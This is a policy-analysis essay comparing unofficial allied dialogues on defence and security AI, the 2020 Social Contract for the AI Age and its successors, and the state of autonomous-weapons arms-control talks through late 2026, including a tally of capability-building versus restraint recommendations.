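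None of the 15 summaries from October 2022 to March 2026 mentions weapons, armed forces or military use. Each is only a few sentences long, so somebody may have raised the matter, but it was never the subject of a meeting. The briefing for July 2026 did mention that the UN secretary-general had renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, and that President Trump had ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on them within 90 days. None of the organisers' five discussion questions were about this, and the summary records no discussion of it.

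Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that guardrails on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible until those two agree. On that view, a forum without China has little to contribute, which could justify leaving military AI off its agenda. Yet they also write that like-minded economic and security alliances can achieve the deepest cooperation on AI governance, and allies could presumably discuss rules for their own armed forces without waiting for Beijing. A simpler explanation may be that a dialogue about standards and product rules attracts officials who work on trade, technology and regulation, and the organisers would have to invite people from defence ministries to discuss autonomous weapons seriously.

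## What do unofficial dialogues on defence and security AI produce?

The Forum for Cooperation on AI has kept military AI off its published agenda, but other dialogues among democracies deal with defence and security directly. Five have published enough to compare. One concerns defence AI in Australia, Japan and the United States, three concern the Quad (those three countries and India), and the fifth was a one-day discussion of AI in Sydney in May 2025. The Australian government funded or supported four of the five. All five ended in advice to governments, most of it about how allies can build, share and sell technology and far less about which uses of AI they should limit or give up.

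### Defence AI for three allies

Australia, Japan and the United States have an official security forum, the Trilateral Security Dialogue (TSD). Researchers led from RMIT University in Melbourne wanted it to take up AI and formed the Trilateral AI Experts Group to work out how. The Australian Department of Defence funded the project with a research grant. RMIT University's *Emboldening the potential for AI collaboration across the Trilateral Security Dialogue* states that the project aimed to find ways to enhance Australia's AI capability and its defence cooperation with the other two countries.

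The group held its first dialogue in Washington in 2023, with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre on weapons of mass destruction, as co-host. The researchers consulted more than 40 people from the defence, diplomatic, intelligence and policy communities. Warren, Hunt and Warren (2023) published the results that August in *The Trilateral Security Dialogue, Defence Cooperation & Artificial Intelligence*.

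Participants complained about American export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern the export of American military goods and the technical knowledge behind them, so an American engineer may need a licence before sharing a design with an Australian colleague. Warren and colleagues write that these controls "have become a major impediment to AI collaboration" despite the long alliance, and they advise the Australian government to lobby harder for simpler exchange. This advice appears in their findings but not in their seven numbered recommendations.

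One participant called American visa and legal requirements for researchers "bizarrely" burdensome. Some suggested giving AI researchers from the three countries a version of Europe's Schengen area, which has no internal border checks. Australian and Japanese researchers both worked with Americans but did little together.

The group also worried that allied forces might arrive at the same battle with AI systems that cannot communicate. Private companies develop most of this technology, and according to one participant they do not automatically assume that it should work with a partner's. A system trained on one military's tactics may also act unexpectedly beside another's forces, and the group later said that unfamiliar insignia could lead it to the wrong target. The group proposed more joint exercises and commanders who tolerate more risk.

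The Washington report also warns about fully autonomous weapons. Defence leaders invariably reject them, but situations in which forces could use them already exist, according to Paul Scharre, an American specialist cited in the report. Warren and colleagues expect this "autonomous creep" to continue without standards on what is acceptable. None of their seven recommendations proposes a limit on autonomous weapons. The closest is for the three governments to discuss shared principles, leading to a joint agreement on ethical uses of AI. The others are a dialogue on protecting research from theft, more military exercises with AI, Australian and Japanese leadership on international standards, an index of data the allies could share, cloud computing for researchers, and more money for Australia's defence innovation agency.

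*Developing an AI Capability Framework for the Trilateral Security Dialogue (TSD)* (Warren, Hunt and colleagues, 2024), the group's main product, came out in July 2024. It draws on three workshops, in Washington, Melbourne and Tokyo, although the group had planned five dialogues. Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that co-published the framework, instead lists consultations in Canberra, Tokyo, Honolulu and Washington. The two lists together name five cities, so all five dialogues may have happened, but neither publisher says so.

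The framework has four elements. Innovation means exchanging talent, technology and data. Ethics means adopting common principles for responsible AI. Interoperability means learning to use AI systems together, mainly through exercises, and security means protecting models and their training data from tampering. Thirteen recommendations follow, including most of the 2023 proposals. One new recommendation is for regulatory sandboxes, which here would temporarily exempt researchers from certain rules, starting with obstacles such as intellectual property and export regulations.

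Warren and colleagues also recommend "perception management" to make the public and companies more comfortable with defence applications of AI. Japanese universities have long been reluctant to work with the country's defence ministry, and large manufacturers such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries fear that military work would tarnish their brands. The Japanese government has already begun to speak of "multi-use" instead of "dual-use" technology, and Warren and colleagues want all three governments to do more of this.

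The eighth recommendation is the clearest restraint in any of the five dialogues. It asks the three governments to ensure human oversight of AI in military applications and to restrict AI's role in "sensitive exercises of force, such as the usage of nuclear munitions". The nuclear part would constrain only the United States, since the other two have no nuclear weapons. Warren and colleagues also do not specify which uses of AI the restriction would cover. If it covered only the order to launch, it would not affect software that interprets warnings of attack.

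### Technology for the Quad

In their framework, Warren and colleagues favoured the TSD over the larger Quad partly because they thought India's caution about security cooperation and its continued purchases of Russian weapons would keep the Quad from sensitive work. Even so, more unofficial effort on technology has gone into the Quad than into the TSD, much of it from Canberra.

The Quad Tech Network began in 2020 with money from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The Australian National University's National Security College manages the network and commissioned papers for it from think tanks and universities in the four Quad countries. The college says the network is "not an official Quad initiative", but the organisers have aligned its objectives with those of the Quad's official working group on critical and emerging technology. The Department of Home Affairs, which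 leads for Australia in that working group, took over funding for the third phase, which brought officials and experts to Canberra for a track 1.5 dialogue in September 2023.

The 2021 papers covered peace and security, connectivity, human rights and ethics, and national security. Rasser (2021), in *Networked*, wrote one of them at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A former CIA officer, he saw a contest between liberal democracies and authoritarian states over who would set the rules for using technology. He recommended that Australia lead the Quad in eight areas:

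- cybersecurity
- supply chains
- 5G and its successors
- digital infrastructure for poorer countries
- joint research and testing
- easier movement of skilled workers
- shared computing and data
- innovation competitions

Only the proposal on computing and data is mainly about AI. It would create a "Quad research cloud" to give researchers in all four countries access to large datasets and the processing power to train models on them. Rasser also notes that the two camps share a general desire for AI systems that are safe to use, but he bases no recommendation on it.

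An overlapping group of institutions began meeting in San Diego in August 2023, in a series later named the San Diego Process. One of the hosts, the Near East South Asia (NESA) Center for Strategic Studies, belongs to the US Department of Defense (Hurtt, *Quadrilateral Critical and Emerging Technology Forum*, 2023). The NESA Center reports 31 participants at the first meeting (*Quad Critical & Emerging Technology Forum*, 2023), 46 at the second, in Tokyo in August 2024, and 73 at the third, in June 2025 (*2025 San Diego Process*, 2025). Participants have included venture capitalists, lawyers and laboratory researchers as well as officials and academics.

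Participants at the Tokyo meeting criticised the Quad for trying to do too much, according to the NESA Center's *2nd San Diego Process* (2024). They thought that a long list of technologies strained the four members' bureaucracies and gave investors little to act on, and that the Quad had gone too far in trying not to look like a security grouping. The meeting produced 22 recommendations, including a Quad logo and website, more fellowships for science students, and public releases of data on security problems at sea.

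Three of the 22 proposals concern AI directly. Participants advised the Quad to focus in the near term on patents for non-generative AI, because so many companies were already competing in generative AI. They also wanted the four governments to announce a common position on regulating AI. Any position would do, including adopting the European Union's risk categories or declaring that each country would decide for itself. Finally, they proposed a "trusted user" status that borrows from the way the financial sector classifies risk. Banks scrutinize some customers more closely than others, and a Quad scheme would presumably do something similar with the people and firms that use AI.

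The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney runs a separate series, the Quad Track 1.5 Leadership Dialogue. The first meeting, in December 2024, drew more than 40 people, according to the Centre's *Polishing the diamond*. The second, in February 2026, brought 35 officials, academics, industry representatives and researchers from the four countries to Sydney under the Chatham House Rule. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade supported both.

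The organisers of the second dialogue asked participants about the risks and opportunities of AI in the Indo-Pacific. The United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026) lists six parts of the resulting technology agenda: norms of responsible behaviour, undersea cables, digital infrastructure for the region, space security, semiconductor supplies, and joint messages about cyberattacks. AI is not one of the six, and it comes up mainly as an export. Participants thought the Quad could use the American AI export programme, through a consortium, to compete with Chinese suppliers in the region. The centre published the paper on 16 June, four days after Washington placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls.

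The United States Studies Centre records proposals for restraint in space and on undersea cables, but none comparable for AI. Participants proposed that the Quad discuss rules for conduct in space, starting with technical agreements that could lead to legally binding ones "when politically feasible". They also wanted laws that punish damage to undersea cables without requiring proof of intent, as Australia's do.

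### A day on AI in Sydney

The same centre had found more interest in AI's dangers nine months earlier, at a track 1.5 dialogue in Sydney on 7 May 2025. It brought together 60 experts with support from Microsoft and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The dialogue was the first of three invitation-only events that year on economics and security. The centre designed them closely with government departments, according to its page for the *Economic security dialogue series*.

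Although the Chatham House Rule applied, the organisers named several speakers, including Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the US National Security Council. According to the centre's *New report spotlights governance challenges in the age of AI* (2025), the visiting experts also held discussions with senior Australian policymakers. Published photographs show the head of the industry department and a Microsoft vice-president speaking, so both sponsors took part in the discussion as well as sharing the costs.

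That record, the United States Studies Centre's *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI* (2025), is largely about Australia's economy. It advises against competing in every layer of AI technology and describes Australia as a possible regional hub with close links to American companies. It also warns that blunt regulation may have unintended consequences. That view would have suited Microsoft, but many economists would agree with it without sponsorship.

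The United States Studies Centre also names three "prime candidates" for more work among allies. The first is finding ways to counter the loss of human control over AI systems, particularly as they approach human ability across most mental tasks. The second is risk assessment by accredited outsiders, who would examine an AI product's whole supply chain. The centre connects this with a "security externality", the harm that an insecure product does to people other than its buyer and seller. Unless somebody measures the risk, the product's price will not reflect it. The third is developing mechanisms to stop criminals and other rogue actors from using AI in cybercrime.

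All three are only headings. The centre does not say who would accredit the assessors or what governments should do if an assessment went badly. It expects AI's dual military and civilian uses to limit cooperation even among close partners, because a government that shares a method for controlling a powerful system may also have to reveal what the system can do.

### Sorting the recommendations

Seven of the 59 recommendations from these dialogues are restraints, meaning that their main purpose is to forbid, limit or check something that people or machines would otherwise do with AI. The other 52 build allied capability, in the broad sense of helping the allies develop technology, act together or win support.

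| Dialogue | Recommendations | Build allied capability | Restrain a use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral AI Experts Group, Washington report, 2023 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Trilateral AI Experts Group, capability framework, 2024 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Quad Tech Network, paper by Rasser, 2021 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| San Diego Process, Tokyo meeting, 2024 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| United States Studies Centre, Sydney dialogue, May 2025 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
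| Quad Leadership Dialogue, technology agenda, February 2026 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 52 | 7 |

The seven are the 2023 call for shared principles, the 2024 proposals for a common ethical framework and for human oversight, the "trusted user" scheme from Tokyo, and the three candidates from Sydney. The San Diego and Quad Tech Network figures each come from one document in a longer series. The count excludes the nine proposals on maritime and economic security from February 2026, none of which would limit AI either.

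Some of these classifications are debatable. Two of the trilateral group's recommendations concern international standards for AI, which can restrain developers as well as help allies exchange systems. They count as capability here because the group mainly argues that common standards build trust and make exchange easier. The Tokyo recommendation on AI regulation would impose restraint only if the four governments chose a strict approach. If all three were counted as restraint, the count would be 49 to 10. The norms for space fit neither category well, since they would restrain states but don't concern AI, and a logo for the Quad builds capability only if the term is defined loosely.

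Many of the 52 recommendations have nothing to do with AI, so counting them all makes restraint look rarer than it is. Of the 27 that concern AI, 20 aim to build capability and seven, or roughly one in four, call for restraint. This is still a rough measure, because it gives a restriction on AI in nuclear use the same weight as a campaign to inform companies about interoperability.

Four of the seven would mainly restrain criminals, untrusted users, suppliers of AI products, and AI systems that escape control. Only the trilateral group's three would limit what the allied governments themselves do with AI, and only the one on human oversight names a particular military use.

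### Why capability dominates

Allies have little reason to limit one another's weapons. Arms control theory begins with enemies, and Australia is not worried about Japanese drones. The three militaries worry instead that their systems may be incompatible and that their own laws keep their engineers from working together. Experts from friendly countries who are asked how to cooperate better will naturally list those obstacles.

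China is the rival that worries them, but no Chinese participants attend who could offer anything in return. In Washington, some American participants thought that fear of Chinese AI had produced "misunderstanding" and hyperbole. They also recognised that American and Chinese experts share some ideas about ethics and privacy, which often get lost in translation. Participants in an allied dialogue can record that observation, but they have no Chinese colleagues there to test it with. Warren and colleagues used the discussion of China to argue for working more closely with like-minded partners.

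The sponsors' purposes probably influence a dialogue before it begins. The Australian defence grant was for a project on building AI capability, so a report full of ways to build it met the department's request. The organisers of the Quad Tech Network shaped its aims around those of an official working group. This influence doesn't require censorship, because a researcher's job is to answer the question in the grant, and a proposal to ban something may fall outside that question.

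The two dialogues at the United States Studies Centre are useful to compare because they had the same organiser. The dialogue on AI, which included a speaker from a government testing institute, named three restraints and no other joint projects. The dialogue on the Quad named no restraints on AI. Microsoft and an industry department sponsored the first and a foreign ministry sponsored the second, but there is little reason to expect the first group to favour restraint more. The subject and the guests seem to explain the difference better than the funding does, though two meetings are limited evidence.

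Inviting arms control specialists does not seem to be enough to shift a dialogue's recommendations towards restraint. A nonproliferation centre co-hosted the Washington dialogue, and the Trilateral AI Experts Group also thanks members of the Arms Control Association, an American organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. The result was still six recommendations for capability and one for restraint. A participant may have proposed a firm limit on autonomous weapons and failed to persuade the others, or the organisers may have left it out. The published reports list the final recommendations but no votes or rejected drafts, so they do not show whether either happened.

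The Australian government backed four of the five dialogues, which may also have influenced the list. Australia buys much of its advanced technology from the United States, so it has good reason to ask for better access. However, the San Diego Process leaned just as heavily towards capability, and its listed partners include no Australian ministry. A dialogue among countries that trade AI systems on more equal terms, or one funded by a disarmament ministry, might produce a different list.

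## What is the Social Contract for the AI Age, and what would it commit anyone to?

Ten professors, former politicians and technologists published the Social Contract for the AI Age in September 2020. It is a general list of rights and duties for everyone who makes, uses or governs AI, whereas the defence and security dialogues advised particular governments about particular obstacles. Political philosophers use "social contract" for an agreement, usually imaginary, in which the members of a society accept common rules in return for protection and order. To test such rules, Nguyen and Pentland (2019), in *AI World Society Social Contract 2020 as Framework for Peace and Security*, ask which arrangements a rational person would accept without knowing whether they would hold power or live under it.

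Unlike the philosophers' social contracts, the 2020 version lists its parties and has signatories. A reader can therefore ask, as a lawyer would, who has a duty, who checks compliance and what follows a breach, but the text does not specify most of this.

### From Madrid to the policy lab

The Social Contract for the AI Age began with the Boston Global Forum, a group that organises discussions among scholars and public figures. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the Democratic candidate for president in 1988, founded the group with Nguyen Anh Tuan, its chief executive. On 21 October 2019, Nguyen and Alex Pentland, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented their plan for a "Social Contract 2020" in Madrid, hosted by the Club de Madrid, an association of more than 100 former presidents and prime ministers of democracies.

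The two organisations wanted a new social contract for somewhat different reasons. Club de Madrid's account of the Madrid meeting, *Digital Transformation and the Future of Democracy* (2019), connects the idea with rising inequality and changing employment. Nguyen and Pentland worried more about abuse of power, and cited China's use of facial recognition for political control and Facebook and Google's use of personal data to influence what people buy.

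Seven authors finished a first version on 5 May 2020. The two organisations had planned to discuss the project in Boston that April with about 15 former leaders and 15 experts, but the pandemic forced them to postpone the meeting and hold it online. The text was complete by then. It is dated 9 September 2020 and carries ten names, including Dukakis, Pentland, the former Latvian president Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga and Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Thomas Patterson, a Harvard professor and another of the ten, presented it on 16 September, the first day of the three-day policy lab.

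The lab could therefore endorse or criticise the text but had little chance to write it. Its final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020), ends by endorsing the text. The organisers held the event publicly and quoted speakers by name, so outsiders can see that Manuel Muñiz, a Spanish secretary of state, and Regine Grienberger of the German foreign office took part. Their presence made the lab a track 1.5 event, but none of the ten signatories signed for a government. The Vietnamese company Tram Huong Khanh Hoa paid for part of the lab, and its chairman spoke in the opening session.

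### Principles and parties

Most of the six principles are too broad for anyone to break in an identifiable way. As Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues (2020), in *Social Contract for the AI Age*, set them out, they are:

- AI must respect human rights, including dignity, the rule of law and privacy.
- People should consider AI systems from the standpoint of both the individual and society.
- The contract should be a basis for sustainable and inclusive development.
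- It should be transparent and accountable, with policies that rest on trustworthy data.
- Communities must have control over their data.
- People at all levels of society need data literacy.

The May version had only four principles and lacked the last two in this list. Those two fit an idea that Nguyen and Pentland had brought to Madrid, in which citizens manage their data collectively, much as workers bargain through unions. Control over data is the most specific of the six principles, but the text does not define "community". It could mean a town, a patients' group or the users of an app, and a company would need to know which of these could refuse it data.

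Dukakis and colleagues then assign rights and duties to five "power centers": individuals, governments, businesses, civil society organisations and AI assistants. Nguyen and Pentland had explained in Madrid that they wanted power to be balanced across society, much as constitutions divide government into branches that can restrain one another.

| Who has the duty | Main duties | Who checks | What follows a breach |
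|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Do not hack or spread disinformation or online hate; pay taxes; supply essential personal data, as in a census | A future monitoring system | Nothing stated |
| Governments | Use AI responsibly and in ways others can audit; pass laws so that AI benefits society; provide a safety net | Civil society; the monitoring system | Possible loss of trade |
| Businesses | Allow independent audits; adopt common standards and rules on data ownership | Independent auditors; civil society; the monitoring system | Unspecified "penalties"; possible loss of trade |
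| Civil society organisations | Monitor governments and firms; promote common norms | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| AI assistants | Support users and help people comply with standards | Communities of users; the other power centers | Nothing stated |

Businesses come closest to having an enforceable duty, since the text provides for audits and penalties. But it does not set out the "common AI values, standards, norms" that companies must adopt, which leaves auditors without a standard to apply, and it does not name anyone who could impose a penalty. In a concept note for the lab, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum had themselves raised doubts about giving companies a share in making public policy, because most participants in such arrangements have private interests and answer to no electorate. The text gives companies a place beside governments without settling those doubts.

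The only consequence a government could face under the contract is loss of trade. Companies "will be incentivized" to do business only with companies and countries that uphold the contract and endorse "Supply Chain 2020", a new global supply chain that is not described. Governments could provide the incentive through tariffs, taxes or their own purchasing, but this is not among their duties in the contract. Any government that did so would also have to reconcile the preference with World Trade Organization rules, which generally forbid members to favour one member's goods over another's.

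The duties of individuals are the strangest part. A system would "monitor and evaluate governments, companies, and individuals" according to their contribution to norms such as honesty and responsibility. Governments would also give citizens who use AI to do good work a kind of credit they could exchange for money, products or services. Together, these measures look uncomfortably like social scoring, which Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues suggested as an early redline in their 2021 report for the Forum for Cooperation on AI.

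Dukakis and colleagues almost certainly did not want that, because the same text protects privacy, free expression and due process. At the lab, Patterson described only an annual index of how countries use AI. But the text does not limit what the evaluators could collect about a person or how anyone could use a low score. It also bans individuals from spreading disinformation while guaranteeing freedom of expression online, and does not say who would decide which rule applies to a given post.

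The Social Contract for the AI Age lists AI assistants as a party, with a duty to "engage with other power centers for mutual support and supervision", although software cannot make a promise or suffer a penalty. Nguyen and Pentland had reasonably called assistants a source of power that needs regulation, but a regulation would have to apply to whoever builds or runs them. The text partly does this by calling for communities of users to govern the assistants. It gives developers no separate duties beyond a code of ethics that has yet to be written.

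### An alliance to enforce it

Two proposals would create the missing authority. One is a United Nations convention on AI, with a specialised UN agency. A convention could bind the states that ratified it, so this is the only proposal in the text that might make the contract's norms law. Dukakis and colleagues say little about its content except that it would require governments and others to respect rules protecting people's rights.

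The other is a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance, which would serve as "the global authority to enforce the Social Contract for the AI Age". The May version, *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020), named eight countries that should join first: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The September version proposes no specific members, which may have made it easier to sign, and calls on all governments to promote the alliance.

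The two proposals also conflict. A UN convention is open to every state, including China and Russia, which would have little reason to accept enforcement by an alliance of democracies. At the lab, Nam Pham, a Massachusetts state official, said that the contract must be enforceable against people and places that do not share its values, and called for more creative ways to enforce it. Paul Nemitz, a senior adviser at the European Commission, thought enforcement through the UN was a noble hope but that history gave little reason to expect it. The summary of the contract in the lab's final report still urges governments to promote the alliance but omits its role as enforcer.

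Dukakis and colleagues compare the contract to TCP/IP, the protocols that let computers on different networks exchange data. Computers must use TCP/IP to get online, so it needs no outside enforcement. The contract would need it, because a government that ignored the contract could go on trading and negotiating as before unless other governments chose to stop it.

The signatories could attempt three of the implementation plan's six steps themselves: the code of ethics, the monitoring system and "AIWS City", a virtual city run on the contract's norms. (AIWS stands for AI World Society, the Boston Global Forum's name for its AI project.) The other three steps, which are recognition by the UN and governments, the convention and the enforcing alliance, depend wholly or largely on states.

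A week after the lab, Dukakis and Vīķe-Freiberga asked individuals to endorse the text by writing to Nguyen (*Governor Michael Dukakis and President Vaira Vike-Freiberga invite thinkers, leaders, and innovators*). They called it a "global declaration", but no government had signed it, so it committed only the people who endorsed it, and only as a matter of personal honour.

### Peace and security without weapons

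The title of Nguyen and Pentland's Madrid talk describes a framework for peace and security in the 21st century, but the talk covers data rights, audits, education and internet access. It says that peace and prosperity will improve if the five centers of power have defined responsibilities, and does not mention weapons or armies. The 2020 text has no clause on them either. The duties it lists for governments concern how they treat their own citizens, so a state could comply with the whole text and still deploy autonomous weapons.

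The text's focus moved further from security over the summer. In the May version, Choucri and colleagues warned that undisciplined use of AI "seriously threatens the stability and security of all societies everywhere". In the September version, the corresponding sentence instead refers to risks to people's wellbeing and the risk of economic, political, social and criminal exploitation.

The omission was probably not due to ignorance, since AI World Society's *The first conference of the Social Contract for the AI Age* lists a US Naval War College professor among those who discussed the project at Harvard in September 2019. One likely explanation is the tradition the drafters chose. Social contract theory is mainly about peace between rulers and citizens within a society, and its usual remedies are rights and divided power. "Peace and security" was also a stock phrase at the forum, which gives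 an award with those words in its name. The Madrid talk opened by congratulating Vīķe-Freiberga on winning it.

### The successors

On 25 January 2021 the forum announced a companion project, an international accord on AI. Boston Global Forum's *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021) lists as goals a consensus on the accord's framework, a Democratic Alliance to support it, and a system to record violations by governments and businesses. The monitoring no longer covered individuals.

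Nazli Choucri, an MIT political scientist and one of the ten signatories, drafted the framework that year. Her *Framework for AI Global Accord* starts from the Convention on Cybercrime and the EU's privacy law. It adds a scientific committee to review new AI systems and a certificate for AI assistants that would put the burden of compliance on their makers. The monitoring again covers individuals, but only their use of AI. The enforcer is now a "World Alliance", without "Democratic" in its name. Choucri asks whether nuclear power or climate change is the best precedent, and leaves the question open.

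Nemitz went further in a paper for a second policy lab in September 2021, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021). He counted more than 80 sets of ethical principles for AI and argued that they could not replace law, because companies that ignore them gain an advantage over those that comply. He also objected that governments had agreed to the OECD and G20 principles without their legislatures, so the principles lacked both binding force and democratic legitimacy. That objection applies even more strongly to a contract signed by ten private individuals.

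Nemitz wanted a treaty with procedures for reporting, decisions, disputes and enforcement. He cited the law of the sea and agreements on nuclear safety and non-proliferation as models, and suggested exploring a role for the UN Security Council. States would either enforce the rules against companies under their jurisdiction or accept rules that bound companies directly. He hoped that China and Russia might join, since every government has an interest in keeping control of its own territory when machines become hard to control. An enforcer made up only of democracies would undermine that appeal. His paper comes closer than any other document in this series to specifying who would check compliance and how, but it is an outline of questions for negotiators and expresses his personal opinion.

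The second lab also launched the Global Alliance for Digital Governance, which replaced the Democratic Alliance. Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed* (2021) describes it as "not an organization" but a network that connects governments, companies, scientists, artists and others. Its coordinators included Dukakis, Choucri, Nemitz and Cameron Kerry, a leader of the Forum for Cooperation on AI. In the lab's final report, Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum expect the alliance to help create a global accord and to "contribute concepts for a mechanism that has enough power to enforce" it. This is a smaller role than that of the Democratic Alliance, which had been proposed as the enforcer a year earlier.

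The virtual AIWS City also gained a physical location. By 2021 NovaWorld, a Vietnamese company that had supported the second lab and had a commercial interest in the city, was developing it in Phan Thiet, on Vietnam's coast. The convention still had no draft and no government willing to propose one.

In September 2025 the forum tried again to recruit countries, proposing an alliance of "trusted democracies" that would start with the United States, Japan, India, Israel and Vietnam (Boston Global Forum, 2025). Only three of the eight countries from May 2020 were still on the list. Vietnam is a one-party state, and the forum justified including it by quoting the head of its Communist Party on reform and opening up. The forum's strong Vietnamese connections, which include its chief executive and the sponsors of both labs, may explain the choice better than any democratic criterion does.

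Two declarations followed in 2026. Boston Global Forum's *Beacon Declaration and Process for the AI Age* (2026), issued at Harvard on 1 May, announces two "pillars": AIWS Trust Infrastructure, which is to provide standards and accountability, and AIWS Lumina, a cultural programme based on "Love, Creativity, and Nobility". The forum reserves the leading role for itself, and its partners (Vietnam Report, Media Tenor in Europe and a body called LDP Global South) must work in line with its strategy. The declaration imposes no duties on states and does not mention a UN convention, weapons or the Club de Madrid. Nguyen has since issued the Lumina Declaration on Human Dignity, an appeal for worldwide action to make AI serve people. Boston Global Forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan Issues the Lumina Declaration on Human Dignity* presents it as the culmination of nearly a decade of work and lists the Social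 Contract among the earlier steps.

Boston Global Forum's *The Birth of the Social Contract for the AI Age* (2025) calls the 2020 text a historic step, though the forum is judging its own work. Most later documents repeat the contract's values but drop some of the means of enforcing them. Nemitz's paper is the exception, but the forum has not turned it into a draft treaty.

### A smaller compact in Sydney

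The record of the Sydney dialogue on AI in May 2025 has a section on the similarly named but much narrower "social compact", which the United States Studies Centre uses to mean the relationship between Australians and the governments and companies that bring AI into their lives. The centre reports that 39 per cent of people in high-income economies trust AI, against 57 per cent in emerging ones, and concludes that enthusiasts must earn trust instead of demanding it. Governments and businesses have to show people how AI improves their daily lives, and productivity gains alone are not a sufficient answer to worries about privacy or fairness.

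This compact has no signatories, agency or global authority, and it asks far less of everyone. But its parties already deal with one another, and if a government or company fails to persuade Australians, voters and customers can respond without waiting for a convention. They may also respond to poor information, and the centre warns that flawed evidence about public trust could lead to unnecessary regulation. Participants disagreed about how much law the compact needs. Some feared a confusing set of overlapping rules, while others doubted that existing laws cover every harm or that regulators can enforce them against systems that nobody can fully explain.

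## How do these dialogues differ from arms control?

New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, settled most of the questions that the Social Contract for the AI Age leaves open. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, was legally binding, and let each side inspect the other's bases. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sharing data the treaty required. Both governments had a strong reason to accept these terms because each could destroy the other.

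That gives six points of comparison: who takes on obligations, what the agreement limits, its legal force, how the parties verify it, how they respond to a breach, and whether they threaten one another. A dialogue among democracies differs from New START on all six. The Trilateral AI Experts Group, for example, asked Australia, Japan and the United States to ensure human oversight of military AI, but the three governments could ignore the request without breaking any promise, and there was nothing to inspect. In most of these dialogues, participants accept only the Chatham House Rule, which forbids them to reveal who said what.

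Comparing these dialogues with arms control treaties is slightly unfair, since a dialogue is one of many meetings that may come before governments write a treaty. The Pugwash conferences didn't bind anyone either. A better question is where a dialogue's advice could end up, which depends on what governments had agreed on AI by late 2026.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and campaigners want a new one on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who launches such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when. The general law of war applies to every weapon, so armed forces that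 use an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but governments have no rule written specifically for autonomous weapons.

Government experts have discussed such a rule for more than a decade. In 2023 the parties asked them to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The experts agreed on a set of elements in 2026, but seeking consensus can weaken a text. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text at a session in Geneva and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

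In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups.

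Early on 21 November, delegates gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed launching negotiations on a rule book, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

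If the parties do agree on a protocol, it will probably prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch calls for that structure in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for banning weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons designed or used to target people directly.

Democracies stood on both sides in Geneva. The United States and Israel voted with Russia and North Korea in October, while Ireland, Belgium and Brazil were among the most impatient for a treaty. Reports conflict on where other democracies stood. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the states that preferred a non-binding deal. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable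 for binding rules. Both reports are second-hand, and a government can support a timetable in public while pressing for softer wording in negotiations. The Trilateral AI Experts Group had advised three governments to ensure human oversight. If the Guardian's list is right, two of them were resisting binding rules on it two years later.

In February 2023, the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing governments pledge to test military AI rigorously, keep its use within international law, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted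 this provision.

The summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, have a wider membership but have also produced only non-binding texts. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. About 60 states supported the Seoul document. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present supported the final text, and the United States and China did not. Shaw and colleagues credit the summits with important work but argue that nuclear and biological dangers can be overlooked in such broad conversations.

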